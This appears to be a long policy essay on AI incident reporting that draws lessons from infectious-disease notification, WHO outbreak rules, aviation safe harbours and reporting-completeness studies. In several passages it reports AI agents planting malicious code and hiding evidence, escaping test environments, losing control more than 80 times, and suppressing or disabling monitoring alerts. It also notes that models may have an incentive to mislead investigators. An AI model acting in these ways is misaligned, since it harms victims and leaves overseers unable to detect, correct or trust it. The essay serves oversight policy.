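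The Pittsburgh study, *Automatic Electronic Laboratory-Based Reporting of Notifiable Infectious Diseases* (2002), estimated that electronic reporting caught 74% of cases and paper reporting 65%, a difference that could have been due to chance. The software read only standard codes, and it missed 25 cases, 22 of them because a technician had typed the organism's name instead. It also reported *Salmonella* when a technician had typed "no" before the code for it, and misread the delivery instruction "UNIT LIST" as *Listeria*.

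Automation probably helps more where paper reporting was worse. Paper had already captured 84% of shigellosis reports in Indianapolis but only 3% of hepatitis B reports, so automation could add far more for hepatitis B. An AI regulator should therefore expect automation to help most with frequent, unremarkable failures that people forget to report, and least with breaches that are already widely discussed.

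*Automated Laboratory Reporting of Infectious Diseases in a Climate of Bioterrorism* (M'ikanatha, Southwell and Lautenbach, 2003) reviewed problems in several states and recommended keeping the old reporting method during a new system's first year. Pennsylvania ran both for eight months. The paper also recommended that an experienced epidemiologist read electronic results before they go to investigators, so automation moves some of the work from the laboratory to the health department.

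### Reports that start in the patient's record

Electronic laboratory reports leave out most of what the doctor knows, such as symptoms, pregnancy and treatment. Electronic case reporting takes that information from the clinic's own records, without asking the doctor to fill in a form. In the United States it works as follows:

1. A doctor enters a diagnosis, or a test result arrives in the patient's record. The clinic's software compares the code with a national list of trigger codes.
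2. If the code matches, the software assembles a case report from the record, including contact details, symptoms, results and treatment.
3. The report goes to a shared national platform. Software there applies the reporting rules of the places where the patient lives and where the clinic is.
4. If the case is reportable, the platform sends the report to the right health department.
5. The clinic receives an automatic answer stating whether the case was reportable, where the report went and whether the doctor still has to do anything, such as telephone the department.

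The trigger list is deliberately broad, and the rules in the third step are narrower. A clinic therefore doesn't need to know every state's list. When a state changes its rules, somebody updates them once on the platform instead of in thousands of clinics.

The number of sites sending these reports grew quickly after the COVID-19 pandemic began, from a few pilot sites to more than 40,000 hospitals and clinics by 2025, including some in every state. Medicare's incentive programme has pushed hospitals to join since 2022. But health departments cannot always use the reports they are sent, and many still accept automatic reports for only some diseases and expect doctors to report the others by hand.

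Automation has removed much of the doctor's work, but health departments have more to read, and they complain mainly about the volume. One visit can produce several versions of a report as the record changes, and each can run to many pages. An old diagnosis copied into a new visit can trigger a report, and so can a test ordered to rule a disease out. The department then has to find the few facts it needs and work out whether the case is new.

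### Who could be the laboratory for AI?

Medical laboratories are independent of doctors, see the evidence in their normal work, and are few enough for a health department to know them all. No party to an AI incident has all three advantages.

| Possible reporter | What it can see | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Which customer ran a system, its network traffic, and complaints about it | Does not normally read what the system wrote |
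| Deployer | What the system did in its business, and who lost by it | Its own settings may have caused the failure |
| Outside evaluator | How a model behaves in tests, sometimes before release | Often depends on the developer for access |
| Affected company | The damage, and its own logs | May not know that an AI system was responsible, or whose it was |
| Insurer | Claims and costs across many companies | Hears late, and only of insured losses |
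| User | Harm that no monitoring tool records, such as bad advice | Rarely knows the version or the cause |

Affected companies and outside evaluators have already done this. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the July breach on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* describes two cases that outsiders reported. In one, the UK's AI Security Institute found that an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to put malicious code into a public software repository and then to hide the evidence. In the other, cybersecurity researchers reported that Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, had escaped its test environment, though it did not break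 into anyone else's systems.

An affected organisation can report only what it notices. The US State Department apparently did not recognise the 20 visa applications as a model's work until Anthropic told it, presumably because they looked like ordinary incomplete forms. Requiring affected organisations to report incidents would work better for break-ins, which they already look for, than for unwanted actions that resemble ordinary use.

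Cloud hosts come closest to laboratories in being few, because a small number of companies run much of the world's AI. But some hosts have a financial interest in AI developers. Amazon is a large cloud host, and Gailmard, Spence and colleagues mention its $4 billion investment in Anthropic in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. A host would also have to read its customers' data to recognise most incidents, which would be far more intrusive than a laboratory reporting a test it was already paid to run. A narrower duty seems reasonable: if a host receives a credible complaint that an AI agent on its servers has attacked somebody, it should report the complaint and identify the customer to the regulator.

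### Agents and models that no developer watches

Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a brief from CSET, propose collecting reports in three ways. The law would require organisations to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could report others under clear guidelines, and the public, journalists and watchdogs could report whatever they found. They argue against relying on only one of these. Voluntary reporting in American healthcare missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. Reports from the public, which made up almost all AI incident data at the time, depend on somebody choosing to submit them. All three kinds of report would share a minimum set of requirements and go to a body independent of the company.

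In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) summarise an October 2026 memo responding to New York's RAISE Act. The memo focuses more on where in the supply chain an incident becomes visible. The act defines frontier models by the computing power and money used to train them. Matias and Zhang argue that such thresholds miss the risk from agents, which depends more on how much an agent can do alone, what tools it has and where people use it. They also point out that developers of open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, often can't see what happens to the models afterwards. They therefore want reporting to cover the whole deployment chain.

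The two proposals fit together, but the memo shows a gap in any scheme that requires only developers to report. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If a criminal released such a worm, the model's developer would have no logs, and there might be no cloud host either. The developer could not report the attack, just as a doctor cannot report a patient who never visited. Only the victims and the security firms they hired would have evidence.

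Extending the duty to everyone who runs an agent would create a different problem, because many of them will never have heard of the law. Matias and Zhang note that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. Small organisations also tend to report slowly even when they know their duty. Silk (2008) found in *Completeness and Timeliness of Infectious Disease Morbidity Reporting* that reports in Georgia took longer to arrive from hospitals with fewer than 200 beds and from those where staff described disease reporting as "non-routine". Gailmard and colleagues warn that overly broad requirements can discourage reporters or swamp the system with poor reports. They would start by requiring reports of narrowly defined, severe events and leave milder harm to voluntary reporting.

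The evidence from disease notification supports requiring reports from a few organisations that see many incidents. For AI, these would be developers, large deployers, and the companies that host models or sell access to them. Everyone else could report through a short public form or by telephone. Victims of computer break-ins often have to report to a cybersecurity authority already. Asking on the authority's form whether an AI agent seems to have been involved might uncover more open-model incidents than requiring reports from everyone who downloads such a model. Nobody has tested this combination, and the arguments for it are based on other industries rather than on measured results from AI.

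### Drafting a report from the logs

A developer could automate its own reports much as a clinic does. A monitoring alert would replace the trigger code. Software would group related alerts, compare the event with the rules in each jurisdiction and draft a report with the system's version, the times, the tools it used and the outside systems it reached. A staff member would then add what the logs can't show, such as who was harmed, and decide whether to send the report. Dixon and Frase recommend exploring this kind of automatic data collection, and Matias and Zhang call for infrastructure that makes reporting less burdensome.

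Logs can contain private conversations, medical details and passwords, so the draft should include only times, versions, counts and actions from them. A short draft also spares the regulator the long reports that health departments complain about.

One incident can easily produce duplicate reports. An agent that repeats one mistake all night could raise a thousand alerts. Similarly, a hepatitis B patient in Indianapolis could look like a new case when a new doctor ordered another test. Software can group alerts that involve the same version, tool and period, and a shared incident number lets a regulator match the developer's report with one from a host or deployer. Regulators should want some duplicates, because they can check two independent reports of one incident against each other.

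False alarms are harder to prevent. A monitoring tool that searches a model's text for plans to steal passwords could flag a model for refusing to steal them, much as the Pittsburgh software missed the word "no". Drafting reports from recorded actions instead of the model's account would avoid some of these errors. It would also help with another of Matias and Zhang's concerns, that models trained by reinforcement learning have an incentive to mislead testers and investigators.

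A person should check the draft, but nobody should be able to use the check to delay it indefinitely. CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, describes a Kaiser Permanente laboratory in California that automatically sent about 300 results a week to the health department but held each batch for 23 hours so that doctors could speak to their patients first. Most of the diseases had a 24-hour reporting limit, so the reports still arrived on time. An AI company could also hold each draft for a fixed time, then send it automatically as a provisional report unless somebody had recorded a reason for stopping it.

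### The hours for one company

Suppose a company's monitoring software raises 600 alerts a year from 300 separate events. Thirty of those events are reportable, and the company must report each one to three authorities. All the times below are assumptions.

| Task | By hand | With automatic drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Check the alerts | 600 alerts × 30 minutes = 300 hours | 300 grouped events × 15 minutes = 75 hours |
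| Prepare the reports | 30 × 6 hours = 180 hours | 30 × 2 hours = 60 hours |
| Adapt them for two more authorities | 60 × 1 hour = 60 hours | 60 × 10 minutes = 10 hours |
| Maintain the software and rules | None | 120 hours |
| **Total per year** | **540 hours** | **265 hours** |

Automation halves the yearly work, saving 275 hours, but setting it up may take much longer than that. In Indianapolis, matching each laboratory's own test names to standard codes took about six person-months. At 160 hours a month, the same work would take this company 960 hours, which it would need three and a half years to make up. If its logs already used a standard format and the matching took only one month, the company would make up the time in about seven months. A regulator that wants small companies to automate should therefore settle the log format before it asks them to build anything.

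The company could save another 75 hours by sending all 300 drafts unchecked. The regulator would then receive 270 reports of events that were not reportable and spend 1,080 hours on first readings, at four hours each. The company can check the drafts in much less time, because its staff know the system and can often dismiss a false alarm in minutes. But then the company decides what the regulator sees. To limit that power, the company could keep every draft it dismissed, with the reason, and let the regulator read a random sample. Reading 20 of the 270 would take about 80 hours a year, and the regulator could use reports from hosts or victims to decide which other dismissed drafts to ask for.

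## Giving reporters reasons to report

If a company can dismiss its own draft reports, reporting works only if the company wants to send the right ones, and an AI developer has strong reasons not to. A developer is reporting its own failure, often to the authority that can punish it, while a doctor who reports measles is describing somebody else's illness. We can therefore learn little from studies of doctors about how developers will behave. A national government reporting an outbreak to the WHO is a closer comparison, because other countries may respond by turning away its goods and travellers. Governments have sometimes kept quiet for that reason.

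### What countries lose by reporting an outbreak

In September 1994, doctors in Surat, an industrial city in western India, began seeing patients with what appeared to be pneumonic plague. About 50 people died, and hundreds of thousands fled the city. Several countries stopped flights to India or banned Indian food, although the WHO had not recommended such restrictions. Estimates of India's losses run to about $2 billion, far more than it would normally cost to treat and contain an outbreak of that size.

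China kept quiet about SARS at first, but this did not spare it losses from the outbreak. The earliest known patients fell ill in Guangdong province in November 2002, but the government did not report the outbreak to the WHO until 11 February 2003, after the WHO had asked about rumours. Ten days later an infected doctor from Guangdong stayed at a hotel in Hong Kong, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. In April a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that Beijing's hospitals had far more cases than officials admitted. The government then raised the city's case count from 37 to 339 and removed the health minister and the mayor. SARS killed 774 people, and one common estimate puts the worldwide economic cost at $40 billion. Nobody can know how much an early report would have reduced these losses.

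South African scientists found the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021 and announced it within days. Britain almost immediately banned flights from six southern African countries, including some that had not found a case, and the European Union and the United States soon followed. An industry survey put cancelled bookings at about a billion rand (some $60 million) in the first two days. Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples taken before the announcement, so the bans came too late to keep it out of Europe. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for being good at detecting variants. An AI developer with unusually thorough monitoring could make the same complaint if it reported more incidents than its competitors and attracted more investigations as a result.

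### Acting on unofficial reports

The 2005 International Health Regulations include a rule meant to protect countries that report outbreaks from excessive travel and trade restrictions. A country whose restrictions go beyond the WHO's recommendations and significantly interfere with international traffic must give the WHO its public health reasons within 48 hours. But the WHO can't penalise a country whose reasons are poor, and the rule did little for South Africa when other countries restricted travel from it after it reported the Omicron variant in 2021.

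The regulations did more to make concealment less useful. Under the earlier rules, the WHO officially depended on what governments told it, but in practice it had begun to use other sources, including a Canadian system that scanned news worldwide. That system was the first to pick up 56% of the 578 outbreaks the WHO verified between July 1998 and August 2001. The 2005 regulations gave the use of other sources a legal basis. The WHO may now consider reports from any source and must ask the government concerned to verify them. The government has 24 hours to give at least an initial reply. If it refuses to cooperate, the WHO may share what it knows with other countries when the risk justifies it.

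In September 2019, the WHO learned unofficially of a suspected Ebola death in Dar es Salaam. Tanzania denied having any Ebola cases but did not share its test data, and the WHO put public pressure on the government by publishing a statement describing what it had withheld. The system worked less well a few months later. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found a public notice about pneumonia cases in Wuhan. The WHO asked China about it on 1 January and received a reply on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline. The reply confirmed the outbreak, but the virus's genome did not become public until 11 January, after several Chinese laboratories had already sequenced it. A demand for verification can get a government to admit that something has happened, but it is much less effective at getting the details.

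AI incidents have unofficial sources too. *The Courtesy Regime*, a blog post by harmoniousdiscourse, recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 breach without knowing which model was responsible. California's SB 53, as enacted, lets members of the public report incidents, but the Office of Emergency Services only has to review reports from developers. The reporting section also doesn't require developers to confirm or deny what outsiders report. With a power like the WHO's, a regulator that received a credible report from a victim could ask every large developer whether its model was involved and require an answer within a day or two.

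### Fines, confidentiality and payment for doctors

American states can punish doctors who fail to report a notifiable disease, but prosecutions are very rare. In California the offence is a misdemeanour, with a fine of $50 to $1,000, up to 90 days in jail, or both. In the Los Angeles study, where doctors had left 89% of cases unreported, consistent enforcement would have meant prosecuting a large part of the profession. A health department also needs doctors to answer its calls about patients, and it risks losing that help if it takes them to court.

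Confidentiality has mattered more, especially for HIV. When a test for the virus became available in 1985, states were already collecting the names of people with AIDS. Many doctors and gay rights groups opposed collecting the names of people who tested positive for HIV. They feared that people would stop getting tested, because anyone whose name leaked could lose a job or insurance. Such a leak happened in 1996, when someone sent two Florida newspapers a health department's list of about 4,000 people with AIDS. Maryland and Texas tried using codes instead of names, but many reports arrived with incomplete codes, which made duplicates hard to recognise.

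CDC researchers looked for the feared drop in HIV testing at publicly funded sites in six states that had introduced reporting by name. Testing rose in four states and fell in two, by 10.5% in Louisiana and 2% in Michigan, and neither fall was larger than expected from earlier trends. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because surveys from the same period found that most people at risk did not know their state's policy, so it could not have deterred them. By 2008 every state had confidential reporting by name, partly because Congress had tied federal money for HIV care to it.

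Confidentiality in disease reporting protects patients, who have done nothing wrong. In an AI incident, the company whose system failed is usually the one that wants secrecy, and its customers have a good claim to know about the failure. Hiding the names of affected users, or of the engineer who reported the problem, is therefore easier to justify than hiding the name of the company.

Governments have also paid for notifications. Britain's 1889 notification act gave doctors two shillings and sixpence for each private case they reported and fined them up to 40 shillings for each one they didn't. India has tried something similar for tuberculosis, since many patients there see private doctors. It made notification compulsory in 2012, and since 2018 private doctors have been able to claim 500 rupees, about $7 at the time, for notifying a case and another 500 for reporting how the treatment ended.

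Private notifications in India rose from under 40,000 in 2013 to about 680,000 in 2019, but the payments can't account for all of the increase. Notifications had already reached about 380,000 in 2017. In 2018 the government also threatened doctors with prison for failing to notify and began to pay notified patients a monthly food allowance. Earlier pilots in Mumbai and Patna had sent staff to private clinics and offered free tests and drugs, so notifying a case also helped the patient.

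A payment of this size would be too small to influence a large AI developer, and a much larger one would reward the developer for having failures to report. Payment makes more sense for outside researchers who find failures in other companies' models. For developers, IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* describes a deposit that a company would pay before joining a reporting scheme and get back in stages if it took part in good faith. A developer would then lose money if it stayed silent, but it wouldn't profit from its failures.

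### What the AI laws threaten and protect

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine for not reporting | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Who can see a report | Not open to public records requests; the state may pass it to other agencies | The office that receives it may share it with other agencies, including the attorney general | The AI Office and national authorities, under confidentiality rules |
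| Protection for staff who speak up | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | None in the act | EU whistleblower directive |
| Immunity for a company that reports | None | None | None, though a report is not an admission of wrongdoing |

Both American fines were once much higher. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 lists a cut in the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes a tenfold cut in New York, where the maximum had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Both laws treat a developer as large when its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and $1 million is 0.2% of that amount. A provider in the EU with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million, or 3%.

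SB 53 also has a gap for smaller companies. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the civil penalty applies only to large ones. New York's law has a similar gap, judging by *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary from the law firm Wiley. According to the summary, New York's 72 hours start when a company formally decides that an incident has occurred or when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it can't put off its duty just by delaying the decision.

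#### When reporting is the cheaper choice

Suppose a developer cares only about money. Reporting an incident would cost it *R* in lawsuits, lost sales and new restrictions. If it stays silent, the authorities discover the incident anyway with probability *p*, and it then loses *D* and pays a fine *F* for concealment. Reporting is cheaper when

R < p × (D + F).

The table assumes that discovery costs the developer $20 million before any fine. It also assumes that reporting costs $20 million without legal protection and $5 million with it.

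| Fine for concealment | Protection for reporters | Reporting is cheaper if the chance of discovery exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | No | 95% |
| $1 million | Yes | 24% |
| $300 million | No | 6% |
| $300 million | Yes | 2% |

With a fine of $1 million and no protection, a purely selfish company would report only what it was almost certain to be caught hiding. The figures are invented, and real companies also care about their reputations and have employees with consciences. But the calculation shows why a small fine can't do much by itself. It also shows why the WHO's use of unofficial reports mattered, since the WHO can't fine anyone and has to rely on raising the chance of discovery.

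In the EU, reporting an AI incident can hurt the company that reports it. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, warns that serious incident reports on high-risk systems often lead to action by the authorities, which can order measures such as a recall or a ban on sales within seven days. Such measures may be right for a dangerous product, but they could discourage companies from reporting, much as the threat of travel bans discourages countries from reporting outbreaks.

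The Commission has said that reporting an incident involving a general-purpose model is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this with the EU's rules on data breaches, under which a notification does not automatically lead to sanctions, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. The protection is narrow in any case, because when a company reports a failed safeguard, the authority learns of the failure and can investigate it.

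California's exemption from public records requests is similarly narrow. It keeps incident reports from journalists and competitors, but the state may send the reports to any appropriate agency. The exemption alone also doesn't prevent someone who sues the developer from asking a court for the company's own copy.

#### Employees as an unofficial source

Jiang Yanyong gave his account of the Beijing hospitals from inside the system, and employees of AI companies could also report what they see from the inside. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against a covered employee who tells the authorities about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide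 an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

However, the law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that late changes to the bill excluded most people who work for AI companies, and the legislature's analysis shows that contractors lost their protection too. An engineer on a product team who notices a failure in the logs would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of illegal conduct, and most near misses break no law. New York's final act has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

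Broader protection would cheaply raise the chance of discovery, because it requires no new inspectors. It would also bring in some mistaken or malicious reports, which somebody would have to check.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November 2026, is the first big test of what happens to a developer after it discloses a serious incident. The Hugging Face breach fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to a state official quoted by Mission Local, and the state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws instead.

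The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that the company obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

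OpenAI says California's suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company points to the technical and independent reports it has published since the breach.

Some of those publications are now part of the case against OpenAI. Boone reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude that their company should publish less, and perhaps investigate less.

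The same lawyer could also draw the opposite conclusion. Much of the state's complaint concerns 50 or more incidents that OpenAI had not made public and documents it allegedly withheld. Fuller disclosure would have removed that part of the complaint, but not the allegations about safeguards. OpenAI also had little chance of keeping the breach quiet, because Hugging Face had already published its notice. The suit will probably have more influence on whether companies report incidents that no outsider has noticed, since they can choose to keep those quiet.

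The fines are unlikely to settle the question. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and it has named two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each entity, the fines would total $400,000. A court could count violations quite differently, but the state also demands that OpenAI give up profits and change how it works, which could cost far more. In the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a group of attorneys general also calls on the company to be more open about the breach. They are more likely to get that openness if companies see some advantage in answering.

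### The case for a safe harbour

A safe harbour rule would provide such an advantage by protecting those who report from some legal consequences. The usual model comes from aviation. In the autumn of 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood its instructions, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines. Six weeks later, on 1 December, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

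The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up a confidential reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were wary of reporting to an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA soon took over collecting the reports. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake can report it to NASA within ten days. NASA removes the names, and the FAA can't use the report to punish the pilot. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it can still record the violation but waives the penalty. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and a pilot with another violation in the previous five years can't claim the waiver.

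*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, compares incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, rail, nuclear power and healthcare. The aviation scheme has received more than two million reports, and Wei and Heim attribute its success to NASA's independence, protection from punishment and the industry's early involvement.

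Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. Developers know about incidents that nobody else can report.
2. Fear of legal consequences stops them from reporting.
3. Protection would remove enough of that fear to change what they do.
4. The extra reports would prevent more harm than the threat of punishment would have.

The gap between OpenAI's 80 incidents and the 27 it disclosed supports the first premise. Evidence from other fields gives some support to the second. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept the reports out of court. But the physicians were predicting their own behaviour, and AI companies have other reasons for silence that a safe harbour can't remove, such as the risk that a competitor will use a reported failure in its sales pitch.

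The third premise looks weaker given the railways' experience. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the aviation scheme and also had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim expect AI to have some of the same trouble. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Their industry also has almost no labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes.

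A pilot is also on the plane, and so has a reason to care about safety that an AI company lacks. The aviation scheme protects the person who made the mistake rather than the airline. Its nearest equivalent in AI would protect an engineer who reports a misconfigured test environment, and could do so without giving the engineer's employer immunity.

#### Does it protect negligence?

The main objection is to the fourth premise. If a developer removes safeguards to save time and its model then breaks into a hospital's computers, a broad safe harbour would let the company escape the consequences by reporting the incident. It could also encourage carelessness, since the company would know in advance that a prompt report would protect it. In its comments on a proposed framework for testing frontier models, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) treats liability for severe harms, with "no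 blanket safe harbor", as the backstop for the developer's other obligations.

Some evidence also suggests that accountability works. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari on American laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. These laws reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10% on average, possibly because they deterred unsafe practices. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thief had taken the encryption key. Complaints fell by about 13% in states that closed this loophole. If attorneys general could not act on the reports they received, some of that deterrence might disappear.

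The objection seems decisive against immunity for the incident itself, but it has much less force against protecting only the report. Germany's data protection law takes the second approach. Authorities can use a company's breach notification in penalty proceedings against it only if the company consents, but they can still prove the same facts from logs, witnesses or other evidence. An AI law could do this too, and limit the protection further with conditions like these:

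- The company reports within a fixed number of days of discovering the incident, and before a regulator or victim asks about it.
- The report includes everything important that the company knows, and it corrects errors promptly. Hiding a related incident ends the protection.
- Deliberate or reckless conduct gets no protection, nor does a failure that the company has reported before and not fixed.
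- Injured people keep their right to compensation.

OpenAI would have had difficulty meeting them. California's complaint states that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, so it could not have reported before the victim asked. The rule would have been more useful for the incidents that OpenAI had not made public. If OpenAI had reported those early, the state could not have used the reports in its case but could still have investigated what had happened.

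Another way to limit the harm is to run two systems. Wei and Heim found that the nine industries rarely combine learning and accountability in one system, because companies won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that fines them. Regulators usually receive mandatory reports of serious harm, while agencies without enforcement powers are better placed to collect voluntary reports. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, similarly argues that information sharing and incident reporting serve different purposes and should have separate mechanisms. The distinction is sensible, though the Forum's members would benefit from a private channel.

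For AI, this would mean reports of deaths, injuries and break-ins go to the regulator, with no immunity beyond the narrow protection for the report's contents. Reports of near misses would go to a separate body and receive stronger protection. Wei and Heim describe a consensus among safety researchers that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss, because it caused no harm. The separate body would need a rule for events that turn out worse than they first looked, or companies would describe break-ins as near misses to protect themselves.

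GovAI proposes a trial of safe harbours, which would reward developers for reporting candidly as well as early. A trial makes sense because nobody has measured how AI developers respond to this legal protection. The regulator could offer it for one kind of near miss, such as a model reaching the internet from a closed test, and compare the number of cases reported with the number that outside evaluators and affected companies find.

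## Estimating how many incidents go unreported

A regulator can't tell whether a safe harbour or a larger fine has improved reporting unless it knows roughly how many incidents went unreported before. Epidemiologists estimate this number by comparing disease reports with other records of the same patients. They have often found that health departments receive reports of fewer than half of diagnosed cases, and many infections are never diagnosed. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched its old test records and found break-ins that neither it nor the affected organisations it could reach had noticed.

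### Where the cases disappear

The shigellosis study that showed the limits of laboratory reporting also shows where the other cases go unreported. CDC's *Shigella Surveillance* (1976) describes how the estimates were made, and CDC's *Limitations of Notifiable Disease Surveillance and Recommendations for Improvement* gives the fullest version of the estimates.

| Stage | People remaining | Lost at this step | What could reduce the loss |
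|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | 100 | | |
| Had symptoms | 76 | 24 | Testing people who feel well |
| Saw a doctor | 28 | 48 | Household surveys, or easier access to care |
| Gave a sample | 9 | 19 | Testing more patients |
| Tested positive | 7 | 2 | A more sensitive test |
| Local health department heard | 6 | 1 | A stricter reporting law |

A stricter duty to report confirmed cases could therefore have recovered only one of the 94 missing infections. A law that also required doctors to report suspected cases might pick up some of the 28 people who saw a doctor, but the department would then receive reports of many patients whose diarrhoea had another cause.

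CDC staff based the estimates on outbreak investigations, interviews and data from health departments in Washington State, rather than on following 100 infected people. They considered Washington's programme typical of the best in the country, so a larger share of infections may have gone unreported nationally. The 1976 report put the share of infections reaching the CDC at 5%, and the researchers concluded that the national count should be multiplied by 20. States reported 14,757 infections for 1975, which would mean about 295,000 occurred. A multiplier like this applies only to similar illnesses. Other researchers have proposed 38 for infections that cause non-bloody diarrhoea, and only two for those that typically cause severe illness.

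The same estimates give very different figures for how complete reporting was. The local health department heard about 86% of positive tests, 21% of patients who saw a doctor, and 6% of all infections. Anyone publishing such a figure therefore needs to say what it is a share of. According to California's complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed about a third of its known losses of control. Like the 86%, that figure covers only the last step, because it leaves out incidents the company never noticed.

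### What the completeness studies found

*Completeness of notifiable infectious disease reporting in the United States* (Doyle, Glynn and Groseclose, 2002) reviewed 33 American studies conducted between 1970 and 1999. Across their 56 measurements, covering 21 diseases, reporting completeness ranged from 9% to 99%. It depended mainly on the disease, averaging 79% for AIDS, tuberculosis and sexually transmitted infections as a group and 49% for all other diseases.

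AIDS, tuberculosis and sexually transmitted infections often have local programmes whose staff look for cases, which probably explains part of the gap. But the comparison can't show how much, because these diseases differ from the rest in other ways too. Tuberculosis, for example, takes months to treat, which gives several people a chance to report the case.

The studies were also hard to compare because researchers used different sources to find unreported cases. Vavalle's list includes laboratory records, billing codes, death certificates and household surveys. For tuberculosis, one study found that clinics at the University of Arizona had reported 6 of 15 cases, or 40%. Another, covering several states and counties, found that health departments knew of 2,697 of 2,711 cases, or 99.5%. Most of the sources also leave out people who never saw a doctor. Household surveys can find these people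 but introduce other errors. During a measles outbreak in Los Angeles, 23% of the children whose parents reported measles turned out to have had chickenpox.

*Completeness of Communicable Disease Reporting, North Carolina, USA, 1995–1997 and 2000–2006* (Sickbert-Bennett, Weber and colleagues, 2011) applied one method to 53 diseases at eight large health systems, matching patients whose billing codes named a reportable disease with the cases the state had received. For 2000 to 2006, completeness was below 50% for 49 of the 53 diseases. Across the health systems, completeness ranged from 1.8% to 29.7%, with a median of 8%. The paper comes from the same research as Vavalle's dissertation.

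Reporting improved after the state began requiring laboratories to report in 1998, but the share of cases reported then stayed at about 10%. Health systems that assigned particular staff to report did no better than the others. Diseases with simple definitions based on a laboratory result were reported more often. For example, 45% of salmonellosis cases were reported, compared with 3% of cases of toxic shock syndrome, which requires a doctor to find at least four symptoms. AI incidents whose definitions depend on judgement will probably also be reported less often.

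The true reporting rates are probably higher than these, because billing codes contain errors. The hospitals had coded nine patients as having smallpox, a disease that no longer existed. The state had reports of 100 of the 1,439 patients with a tuberculosis code, or 7%, but a check of medical records confirmed only 29% of the coded cases. If only 29% of the 1,439 patients had the disease, there were about 417 true cases, and completeness was closer to 24%. An AI auditor who counted every monitoring alert as an unreported incident would likewise overestimate how many incidents go unreported.

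### Asking instead of waiting

Vavalle cites evidence that active surveillance, in the form of regular calls and letters to doctors, was 2.6 to 4.8 times as effective as waiting for reports. In 1993 a rural county in North Carolina tried active surveillance for two months. The health department knew about 79% of the chlamydia cases in hospital laboratory records from those months, compared with 55% from the months when it waited for reports. For gonorrhoea, it knew about 88%, compared with 72%. The active months included only 24 cases of each disease, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

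Asking about cases works only if the person who answers knows about them. In Italy's Marche region, officials routinely checked by telephone for sudden limb paralysis in children, the warning sign for polio. *Two-Source Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Incidence of Acute Flaccid Paralysis* found that the calls identified 0.54 cases a year per 100,000 children, while hospital discharge records contained 2.72. The estimated true rate was 3.84, so the calls found about 14% of cases.

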